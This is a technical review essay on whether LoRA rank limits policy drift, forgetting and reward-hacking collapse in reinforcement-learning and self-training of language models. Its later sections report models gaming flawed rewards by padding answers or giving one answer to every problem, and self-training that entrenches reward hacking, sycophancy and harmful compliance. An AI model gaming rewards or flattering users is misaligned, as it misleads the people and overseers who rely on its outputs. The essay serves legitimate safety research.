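A rank-one adapter still trains millions of values. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how many of them reinforcement learning needs. Working at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, they developed TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V hold the largest components of W's singular value decomposition (two in the main experiments), and each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Different matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number. The method changes how the network combines directions it already uses heavily. Each matrix's update has a rank of at most two, but the method can update matrices throughout the model.

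GRPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%, and training a single parameter improved it by about 4 percentage points. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% and the 13-number version at 91.8%. The gain is clearer across six benchmarks that include harder problems. The untrained model averaged 40.3%, 13 numbers gave 50.1%, 196 gave 53.2% and full fine-tuning gave 55.2%. So 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, and 196 achieved 87%. (The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier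 study whose training recipe Morris and colleagues followed.)

These results suggest that the model needs to retain less than one bit per answer. The GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers to each, for a total of 90,000 rewards. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can store at most 208 bits. Most of the rewards must therefore have provided information that was redundant or that the improvement didn't require.

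Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge needed to solve the problems and that training mainly had to change its style, such as by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform similarly, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the experiments used mathematics, so other skills may require more trained parameters.

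A tiny update can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Other experiments have produced harmful behaviour with rank-one adapters.

### Sparse updates that are not low-rank

Even if a few numbers are enough, full fine-tuning does not quite produce a low-rank change on its own, according to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). A rank limit could therefore still remove something. The paper compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

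The updates were sparse but not low-rank. In the four models with reported ranks, the updates' average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. A sparse matrix can have full rank. For example, a large diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, although nearly all its entries are zero. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the layers and matrices.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-training method applied to unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. Self-training uses the model's own text, so it will probably produce sparse updates too.

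However, sparsity doesn't offer an easy guard. When the researchers repeated the training and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model, with equal or better accuracy. Any unwanted behaviour would presumably have come back along with the skill.

Knowing that an update has full rank also reveals little about which directions matter, because rank counts even directions in which the change is tiny. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* describes a test that keeps only the strongest rank-one component of each update and scales it up to the size of the full update. The resulting model reasons almost as well as the fully trained one, and adding more components barely helps.

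*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the base model performed significantly better when it continued from the opening tokens of a rank-one model's reasoning. The rank-one component therefore seems to work partly by changing a few influential tokens, which lead the base model into reasoning it could already do.

A rank limit may still reduce drift. A rank-one adapter leaves out the many weaker directions with little loss, so it should reduce any drift that comes from them, but it will keep any that comes from the dominant direction.

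### When high-rank adapters fail to learn

In one set of experiments, low rank did prevent a serious failure. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, and made one pass through the data. The model had no supervised warm-up, so it had to learn the answer format as well as the mathematics. Every rank had the same learning rate and the same α of 32. These were the results:

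| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Effective rank of the update | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 18.0 |

The decline from 79.3% to 73.1% may be noise, since accuracy for other training methods varied by around ten points between random seeds. The fall to 4.7% is far too large to be noise. Sampling up to 16 answers per problem did not restore accuracy at rank 256. Larger batches reduced accuracy further, and at rank 64 it dropped to 8.7% when the batch size went from 64 answers to 128. A second seed gave almost the same result.

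The bottom row of the table gives each update's effective rank, which measures how widely the update spread over its available directions. Kazakov and Javat squared the update's singular values, divided each square by their total to get shares pᵢ, and calculated the effective rank as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). An update spread evenly over ten directions has an effective rank of 10, while one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in two directions has an effective rank of about 1.4.

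At rank 256 the effective rank was only 18, so the adapter concentrated most of its change in a small fraction of the available directions. This alone doesn't explain the failure, because the rank-64 adapter had a lower effective rank and still learned. Kazakov and Javat argue that the form of the adapter matters more than its rank. DoRA and QuanTA, two alternatives to LoRA, spread their updates more widely and trained successfully.

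Full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, also worked, reaching 77.3% with the same seed as the table. Allowing too many directions therefore can't alone explain the failure. It seems to be a problem with high-rank LoRA under this training recipe.

Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attributed the difference to batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and other training choices combined. Thinking Machines Lab kept the learning rate constant during each run, but when Kazakov and Javat tried that at batch size 64, every method failed immediately, so they switched to a rate that rises briefly and then falls.

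They also acknowledge that tuning the learning rate for each rank could move the point of failure. The learning rate may not fully explain the failure, since Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, at least in supervised training.

The high-rank adapters also failed in a different way from safety drift. The curves Kazakov and Javat published for batch size 256 show these adapters' accuracy staying near zero throughout training. They never learned the task, so there was no period of successful training followed by a loss of good behaviour. Low rank made training more reliable here, but the experiment did not measure whether it preserved the model's existing abilities.

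### A flawed reward at rank one

In self-training, a pass-or-fail reward carries few enough bits to fit into a rank-one adapter, whether or not it measures what the developer wants. If the reward favours a bad habit, learning it takes no more capacity than learning a good one. Rank one is the lowest rank available, so the developer cannot keep the bad habit out by reducing the rank further.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with GRPO at LoRA ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and with full fine-tuning. It compared three rewards, with three runs for each combination. With the reward that checked the final answer, rank 1 reached 55.0% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 55.3%, up from 37.5% before training.

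Another reward came from a model that judged how plausible each line of reasoning looked, without knowing the correct answer. Accuracy first rose to about 48%. Then the answers grew longer, because extra lines could earn extra reward, until they hit the length limit before stating a result. Accuracy fell to zero by steps 60 to 80. This happened at every rank, including rank 1, and under full fine-tuning, despite a KL penalty in all the runs.

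Gernitis traces the collapse partly to how the training code added up rewards across lines, which made some updates far too large even before the answers became long. A different way of dividing the reasoning into steps might have avoided the collapse. With only 100 problems, the tests also could not detect small differences between ranks. But if the rank limit had been strong enough to filter out the exploit, the rank-1 adapter should have kept at least some accuracy, and it kept none.

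The remaining reward came from a larger model that scored every token, which supplies much more information than one result per answer. Higher ranks still had no advantage, with rank 1 scoring 42.7% and full fine-tuning 42.0%, which is evidence against the idea that the bit count determines the necessary rank. Gernitis concludes that training stability matters more than the amount of information.

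The runs may have been too short to settle that point. They used 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens each, or under 2.5 million scored tokens. A rank-one adapter on the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million trained values, which could hold 2.3 million bits at 2 bits each. At about one bit per token, even this reward would have supplied barely enough information to fill the adapter.

The bit count does not cover drift that earns no reward, such as a loss of refusals while the model learns arithmetic. A lower rank also does not necessarily keep the model's outputs closer to the original model's in KL divergence.

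## Policy drift at different ranks in a 300-step experiment

A low rank might still limit how far a model's outputs move, even if it doesn't stop the model from learning whatever the reward favours. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that it does, in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They trained the same models at six LoRA ranks and tracked the KL divergence from the original model, which they call policy drift. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model viewed as a set of output probabilities.) Policy drift is broader than safety drift because it includes the improvements that training was meant to produce.

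### Six ranks, with and without a KL penalty

The team used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K. They attached adapters to all the linear layers at ranks 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. At each rank they trained for 300 steps, once with a KL penalty of strength 0.05 and once without it. The reward gave points for correct answers and for the right format, so it was not self-generated. The team did not count refusals.

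The practical aim of dropping the penalty was to save computing time, since the penalty requires running the original model alongside the new one. Dropping it shortened training by about 5% to 11% on average and made little difference to accuracy.

In all three model families, KL divergence rose with rank. Adapters of rank 16 or below stayed close to the original model, while those of rank 64 or above diverged roughly ten times as much.

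For Gemma alone, the team also compared rank 16 with full fine-tuning. Both rank-16 runs, with and without the penalty, stayed about a factor of ten below the matching full fine-tuning runs throughout. The penalty itself lowered the divergence only modestly under either method. (This may say little about KL penalties in general, because the team tried only one strength and, as they acknowledge, used a common implementation whose gradients are biased.)

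Full fine-tuning's reward fell to zero without the KL penalty and ended at 3.0 with it. Rank 16's reward ended just below 4.0 with or without the penalty. Rottman and colleagues conclude that low rank can partly substitute for a KL penalty, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

The low-rank adapters may have drifted less partly because they learned less. These are Gemma's GSM8K scores after training:

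| LoRA rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the penalty (%) | 48.2 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| Accuracy with the penalty (%) | 48.6 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 46.4 |

Without the penalty, accuracy rose with every increase in rank, as did the divergence. Qwen and Llama showed no steady rise, and each score comes from a single run, so the pattern could be chance. The published results also omit the untrained models' scores, which makes it hard to tell how much any adapter learned.

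### Rank, learning rate and step size

A more serious problem is that the comparison with full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, 0.000005, for both methods. LoRA generally needs a rate about ten times higher, so the adapters may simply have changed more slowly.

A modest difference in speed would be enough to explain the roughly tenfold gap in KL divergence that Rottman and colleagues observed. For small changes to the weights, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so an update about a third as large produces about a tenth of the divergence.

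The collapse of full fine-tuning is also unusual. Kazakov and Javat fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B without a KL penalty, and the model averaged 73.2% on hard mathematics problems over three random seeds. Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen 2.5 3B without a penalty, at learning rates at least twice the one used for Gemma. Their models improved on the new tasks and kept nearly all their earlier abilities. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't generally ruin full fine-tuning, and the collapse may reflect the training recipe for Gemma or bad luck in a single run.

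Step size could also explain part of the difference between ranks. Rottman and colleagues don't report the scaling constant α, and if they raised it along with the rank, the higher-rank adapters would have taken larger steps overall.

Rank can also affect how fast a layer learns in other ways. *When Gradient Importance Lies* trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with GRPO, giving some layers higher ranks than others, and the higher-rank layers received more of the gradient. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower than when the same number of trained values was spread evenly across layers. A fair test of whether rank itself limits drift would tune the learning rate for each rank and compare models that had reached the same reward.

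Three hundred steps are too few to show whether a low rank caps drift or only slows it. Training can also look healthy for most of that time and then fail. In one of Kazakov and Javat's runs, which used a different kind of adapter and a constant learning rate, the reward peaked near step 200 and fell to almost zero by step 280.

### A bound that loosens with every step

Rottman and colleagues also argue mathematically that rank limits drift. They analyse a single-layer network whose weights are a frozen matrix W₀ plus an adapter BA. A sigmoid function turns each output into the probability of a "yes".

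The argument first shows that if no log-probability changes by more than δ, the KL divergence is at most δe^δ. It then limits δ by how far A and B have moved and how large they were at the start. Since each training step can enlarge A and B by only a certain factor, this gives a limit after t steps:

D ≲ M e^M, where M = C(2√r + √d + √k)² and C = η√k G t(1 + η√k G)^t.

Here r is the rank, d and k are the dimensions of the weight matrix, η is the learning rate and G is a limit on the size of the gradient. The symbol ≲ means the inequality holds with high probability. The derivation also assumes the changes remain small.

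Rank has little influence on this bound. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, √d and √k are both 64, so the squared bracket is (2 + 128)² = 16,900 at rank 1 and about 22,700 at rank 128. From rank 4 to rank 128, the range the experiment covered, it rises by only 30%. When M is small, the bound on the divergence rises by about a third, whereas the measured divergence rose about tenfold. When M is large, the exponential widens the gap between ranks, but by then the bound is too loose to be useful.

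The number of steps matters far more. With the experiment's learning rate and G set to 1, the largest value any gradient entry can have in this network, going from 300 to 3,000 steps multiplies C by about 24. Even at 300 steps and rank 4, M is about 1,800, so the bound permits a divergence of more than e^1,800, while the divergences in the LoRA runs were mostly below 1. A smaller G would tighten the bound, but the bound would still grow without limit as training continued.

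The explanation for the effect of rank is weak as well. Rottman and colleagues attribute the effect to a factor of √r that multiplies an intermediate version of the bound. That factor comes from bounding a matrix's effect on a vector by the matrix's Frobenius norm. Using the matrix's largest singular value instead gives a tighter bound without the √r. The factor is also missing from the final formula, where rank matters only because random starting matrices are larger at higher ranks.

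Real LoRA differs from the model on this point because B starts at zero. The model also leaves out LoRA's scaling factor, α/r. With α fixed, this factor is 32 times smaller at rank 128 than at rank 4, which would more than cancel the 30% rise and make the bound tighter at higher ranks.

Rottman and colleagues present the theorem as intuition rather than a prediction for real language models. They point out that small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones, and a single-layer analysis can't capture that growth.

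A bound that keeps loosening doesn't prove that drift keeps growing, but this one gives no reason to expect a ceiling. A ceiling could also limit reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make the language a model uses drift without limit, and that capping this language drift lowers the highest average reward the model can reach.

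### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Using a low rank to keep the KL divergence small would protect earlier behaviour only if lower divergence means less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues report the closest relationship between the two. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) across both reinforcement learning and supervised training.

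Putting the new model first in the divergence, as Rottman and colleagues did, worked almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed had an R² of 0.58 at best. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't test rank as a predictor because every training method they used produced full-rank updates.

The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 3B trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The tests of forgetting covered general knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions, but not refusals.

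They also tested whether a smaller divergence causes less forgetting. In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of probabilities were fully correct. Suppose the network gave a probability of 40% to the label 2, 10% to the label 4 and the rest to odd labels. The fully correct answer closest to these predictions keeps the same proportions, with 80% on 2 and 20% on 4. Supervised training on these closest correct answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

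Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning tends towards the fully correct solution closest to the starting model, because it learns from answers that the model already gives. This may be why their language models forgot so little without a rank limit or a KL penalty. If so, some of the stability in LoRA experiments may come from reinforcement learning rather than from the low rank.

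*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, and that removing the KL penalty usually made little difference. But it found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between KL divergence and forgetting. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line, which isn't directly comparable with the R² for the curves that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation.

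GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in each of their published comparisons, but among the other methods, a larger divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. For example, they used supervised training to teach Llama-3.2-1B general-knowledge questions, once with its own correct answers and once with answers from a larger model. Training on its own answers gave a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 percentage points on other tasks. Training on the larger model's answers gave a larger divergence, 48.4, but a loss of only 28.9 points.

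Divergences from different tasks were even harder to compare. After GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks. A small Qwen model trained on its own answers to general-knowledge questions had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points. A developer therefore can't choose one value of the KL divergence and treat everything below it as safe.

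*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but that the relationship was often reversed on another. Each correlation was based on only six trained models, so neither result is firm.

### Which prompts the divergence covers

Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measured divergence on prompts from the new task, which a developer always has. These prompts include no harmful requests, so the measurement, like a KL penalty computed only on mathematics problems, does not show how the model's responses to such requests change.

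The same change inside a model can affect two prompts differently, so checking only one prompt can miss drift on the other. In the sigmoid network that Rottman and colleagues analysed, suppose an update lowers the pre-sigmoid output by 2. On a mathematics prompt where that output was 9, the probability of "yes" falls from 99.99% to 99.91%, and the KL divergence is about 0.001. On a harmful request where "yes" means refusing and the output was 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%, and the divergence is 0.46.

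Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show what a guarantee would require. They prove that the average score on an earlier task can change by at most

B√(HD/2),

where B is the difference between the best and worst possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token. D must come from the earlier task's prompts and from answers that the old model writes to them.

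Applied to refusals, with a score of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, B is 1. If answers have at most 100 tokens and D is 0.0002 on a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate on those requests can change by at most 10 percentage points. At a D of 0.02, the limit is 100 points and guarantees nothing. Divergence on the new task can stand in for D only if the new and old prompts are similar enough. (Some methods that protect safety behaviour measure divergence on safety prompts directly.)

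Luo and colleagues also trained models that handle images and text on a sequence of tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts did not reduce the forgetting, and it made the models learn less of the new tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues found only mild forgetting, perhaps because their tasks were less varied and more familiar to the models.

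In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) measured responses to harmful requests before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They did not vary the rank. Across six trained models, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and they concluded that this kind of training preserves safety.

However, harmful responses became more common in most of the models. The average fell mainly because of two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had responded harmfully to 62.6% of the requests in the largest test before training. In that test, the share of harmful responses rose in the other four models. The largest increase, from 9.9% to 15.7%, was in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that had started with the lowest rate. This happened even though Cho and colleagues had trained it with a KL penalty ten times as strong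 as the one for their 7B models. The penalty covered only the mathematics prompts used in training.

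## Majority-vote rewards and the collapse of self-trained models

In most of the reinforcement learning runs described so far, the reward came from a fixed answer key. A majority-vote reward comes from the model's own answers, so every update to the model also changes the reward. Training on this reward can raise accuracy for hundreds of steps and then leave the model giving the same answer to every question. According to a recent theory, this collapse comes from a direction in weight space that many problems share, which is some reason to ask whether a rank limit would help.

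### How a majority vote rewards right and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers a geometry problem and a counting problem eight times each. On the geometry problem, it gives the correct answer, 12, five times and 15 three times. On the counting problem, it gives a wrong answer, 30, five times and the correct answer, 24, three times. The majority vote treats 12 and 30 as correct. On both problems, GRPO gives each majority answer an advantage of about +0.77 and each minority answer about −1.29. If training continues until the model always gives its majority answers, accuracy rises from 62.5% to 100% on geometry and falls from 37.5% to 0% on counting, so the average stays at 50%.

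Majority-vote training raises average accuracy when the majority answer is right more often than a single sampled answer. For example, if a model faces ten problems with two possible answers each, and is right 60% of the time on eight and 40% of the time on the other two, its average accuracy is 56%. Training it to always give its majority answer raises this to 80%, although it has learned no new mathematics.

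He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. They tested this by training on each of four problems separately. The majority answers started with probabilities between 7% and 15%, and all four were above 98% after 50 steps. In a similar experiment with a confidence reward, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct on only 3 of 25 problems, and on the other 22 it only made the model more certain.

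This account treats each problem separately. It predicts that accuracy will rise to the level of the initial majorities and stay there, which is not what happens in long runs on large datasets.

### Early gains, then one answer for everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) called their version of the method self-rewarded training (SRT). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an algorithm similar to GRPO, sampling 32 answers to each problem, and tested it on three held-out sets of competition problems. When they trained on MATH or on 919 old AIME problems, SRT did about as well as training on the true answers, and at its peak roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

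On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, SRT also improved quickly at first. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed while the majority-vote reward rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer 1.

A model that answers 1 to every problem earns the full majority-vote reward without solving anything, because its answers always agree.

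The collapse occurred with more than one model and dataset. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data. A weak KL penalty did not prevent collapse, and the KL divergence from the original model jumped just as accuracy began to fall.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings. For five kinds of self-generated reward, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps.

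The other rewards failed in different ways. A reward for the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for low uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Changing the labels or the data worked better than tuning. Shafayat and colleagues computed the majority answers once with the original model, stored them and trained on those fixed labels. Training stayed stable and accuracy was similar to SRT's best. With fixed labels, a model can't increase its reward by drifting towards one answer for every question, which removes the feedback that drives the collapse. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse for three passes through the data, although the researchers note that it could still happen in a longer run. A developer can also stop training at the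 peak, but finding it requires some true answers. The team used them for 1% of DAPO.

### Why more problems make it worse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking, in which the reward rises as real performance falls. In three repetitions with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

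Their explanation is that a small dataset leads to local overfitting. The model can become certain of 32 particular answers without changing much in general, whereas a large dataset requires changes that affect all its behaviour. As evidence, they report a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. Because the divergence only about doubles between a healthy model and a collapsing one, a developer could easily miss the warning.

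Shafayat and colleagues suggest another reason for the stability of small datasets. Once all the answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the problem stops contributing to the updates. In He and colleagues' experiment, the model trained for the same number of steps on each dataset, so it saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32 but only about 37 times in the set of 512. Its answers to the problems in the smaller set therefore had far more opportunity to agree.

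Training on wrong majority answers did little harm even when the dataset was small. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which almost every initial majority was wrong, and training on them still improved scores on other competition problems. In another experiment, which used a confidence reward, training on a single problem that the model mostly got wrong could correct its answer to a different problem. Updates from one problem clearly affect answers to others, which isolated overfitting does not explain.

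### A direction that all the problems share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size with a simplified model of N problems, each with two possible answers, "plus" and "minus". The leaning on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

and the probability of answering plus is p = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). The number uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all of them. In a language model, v could stand for anything that moves all the answers the same way, such as a habit of giving short answers or a favourite number. The constant λ is the strength of this coupling.

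Suppose the model gives three answers to each problem and the majority earns the reward. With a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, the average push on a problem's leaning is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.7 this is +0.084, and at p = 0.3 it is −0.084, so the push is always towards the answer that is already more likely. If half the problems favour one answer and half favour the other by the same amount, their pushes on v cancel.

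That balance is unstable for undecided problems, those with p between 0.21 and 0.79, and stable for more confident ones. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.60 and half have p = 0.40, and a chance change in v raises these to 0.62 and 0.42. The pushes are then +0.057 and −0.039, so they no longer cancel and v moves further towards plus. If the probabilities instead rise from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.91 and 0.11, the pushes are +0.067 and −0.076, and v moves back.

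Whether the model collapses depends on a race. Each problem is also becoming more certain through its own uᵢ, and once most problems are confident, the shared shift stops growing. But training averages over all N problems, so each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the signal, while v collects a contribution from every problem. Doubling the number of problems doubles the time they take to become confident, and v grows just as fast as before. By the time the problems leave the undecided range, the shared shift has grown by a factor of e^(λ²NG), where

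G = ln(F*/F₀).

Here F* = 0.096 is the largest possible value of F, and F₀ is its value at the start of training.

Take problems that start with a leaning of 0.5 in either direction, which means a probability of about 62% for the more likely answer. Then F₀ is 0.0575 and G is about 0.51. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²NG reached about 2.6, at which point the shared shift has grown about 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

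N = 2.6/(λ²G).

This gives a threshold of about 506 problems when λ = 0.1 and about 126 when λ = 0.2. In the simulations, the thresholds were 536 and about 100. Above the threshold, every problem ended with the same answer, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward approached 1.

The closeness of 506 to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse is not evidence for the theory. Ding chose λ = 0.1 for the simulations, and nobody has measured the corresponding value in He and colleagues' language model.

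The better evidence for the theory is which models collapsed and when. The theory predicts that less certain models collapse sooner, because more of their problems start in the undecided range. In He and colleagues' experiments, base models started out less certain than related models with further training and collapsed sooner. The theory may also explain why SRT was stable on the easiest third of DAPO. One version of that subset consisted of the problems with the largest majorities, on which the model was already confident.

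In the simplified model, some systems never collapse. Even with ten times the usual training, no answers flipped when every problem started with a probability above 0.79 for its preferred answer, and small sets of less certain problems did not collapse either. The shared shift in these systems had a cap, which the tuned language models lacked.

### Removing the shared direction

Ding then tested the theory on a small transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly on true answers, then continued with a majority-vote reward. The ordinary network collapsed more often with larger datasets. In one set of runs, none of the six networks collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

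Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancels any change that moves all the outputs equally. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding a single adjustable number to every output, and 335 of 336 runs collapsed when this number had a strong influence. The subtraction had also strengthened a protective effect, in which becoming more certain about one problem makes the network more certain of its existing answers to others. But adding the number left that effect nearly unchanged, so the shared direction is the likely cause of the collapses.

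The numerical predictions did not transfer as well. For the most confident ordinary network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A more detailed simulation based on measurements of each initial network was right in 71% of cases, compared with 73% for predicting collapse every time, though it ranked the networks by risk fairly well. The errors arose partly because the coupling strength changed during training in some networks.

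Damping the shared direction did not protect accuracy either. Ding added a bonus for keeping plus and minus answers balanced across each batch. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 runs ended up giving every problem the same answer, compared with seven of eight without it. But accuracy still fell to about 50%. When the bonus held back the strongest direction affecting many problems at once, one of several others grew in its place, and the network became confident in a rule unrelated to the sums. A guard that blocks one harmful direction can fail in the same way if training can use others.

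### What a rank limit might do

Ding did not test LoRA or any pretrained language model, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from the theory. The collapse needs only one direction that moves many answers together, and even a rank-one adapter can contain one. If it does, a rank limit removes none of the feedback that makes the shared shift grow.

A limit could even make collapse easier. For a real network, Ding replaces λ² with measurements of how updates affect the answers, and the threshold becomes

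N = 2.6k/(Gc − 2.6s).

Here k is the effect an update has only on its own problem, c is the effect that moves all answers the same way, and s is the protective effect. With G = 0.514, k = 1, c = 0.01 and s = 0, the threshold is again 506 problems. If an adapter halved k without changing c, the threshold would fall to 253. If it instead raised s to 0.001, it would increase the threshold to about 1,020.

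A rank-one update may produce stronger coupling because it can move a matrix's output only along a single line, which gives the model's answers to different problems fewer ways to change independently. But the update can move the outputs for different inputs in opposite directions along that line, which could strengthen the protective effect. A rank-one adapter for a whole language model also has millions of trained values, which may leave ample room for changes specific to a few hundred problems. If the adapter happened to exclude the shared direction, collapse by this route would become less likely.

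The nearest evidence comes from Gernitis's experiment, where models exploited a flawed judge at every rank, but that reward came from a separate model rather than a majority vote. A direct test would train models on majority votes, varying the number of problems at several ranks and tuning the learning rate for each rank, to see whether the threshold changes with rank. It would also need matching runs that use true answers, since high-rank adapters can fail even with a verifiable reward.

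### Self-generated labels and existing flaws

Self-generated signals can damage more than mathematical accuracy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started with models they had deliberately given a flaw. Some had learned reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the known tests. Others were sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. A third group had learned to give risky financial advice, which can lead to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics (emergent misalignment).

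Each flawed model then wrote answers to new prompts and trained on them. Africa and Mani used several ways to generate the answers, such as sampling three and keeping the one in which the model was most confident, or asking the model to revise its own draft. This was supervised fine-tuning on self-generated labels rather than reinforcement learning with a majority vote, but both reward a model for agreeing with itself.

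The results depended on the flaw and the model's size. In models with 7 to 20 billion weights, reward hacking fell in 58% of runs, by an average of 9 percentage points. In models with 70 billion weights, it fell in none of the ten runs and rose by an average of 23 points. Emergent misalignment still fell in all ten large-model runs. Africa and Mani call the large-model results exploratory because they had only one random seed for each combination of model and method. They suggest that larger models may carry out reward hacking more coherently, so that it survives when the model trains on its own answers.

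Sycophancy usually got worse in the smaller models. It rose by an average of 20 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version. Selecting among answers seems to have contributed to the increase, since sycophancy stayed about the same on average when models trained on the single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring or revision. Reward hacking still fell by 7 points with this simpler training.

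A majority vote could entrench a flaw in the same way. If a model confirms a user's mistake in 70% of its answers, the majority of three answers confirms it about 78% of the time, and training on the vote would make such answers more common. This example is hypothetical, and Africa and Mani did not measure the effect. They found that harmful compliance usually increased after training, though they report different averages for it.

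All these models were trained with LoRA at rank 32, and self-training still made existing flaws worse. Africa and Mani did not vary the rank or compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they can't rule out that the restriction reduced the damage.

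## Loss of safe behaviour in systems that train themselves

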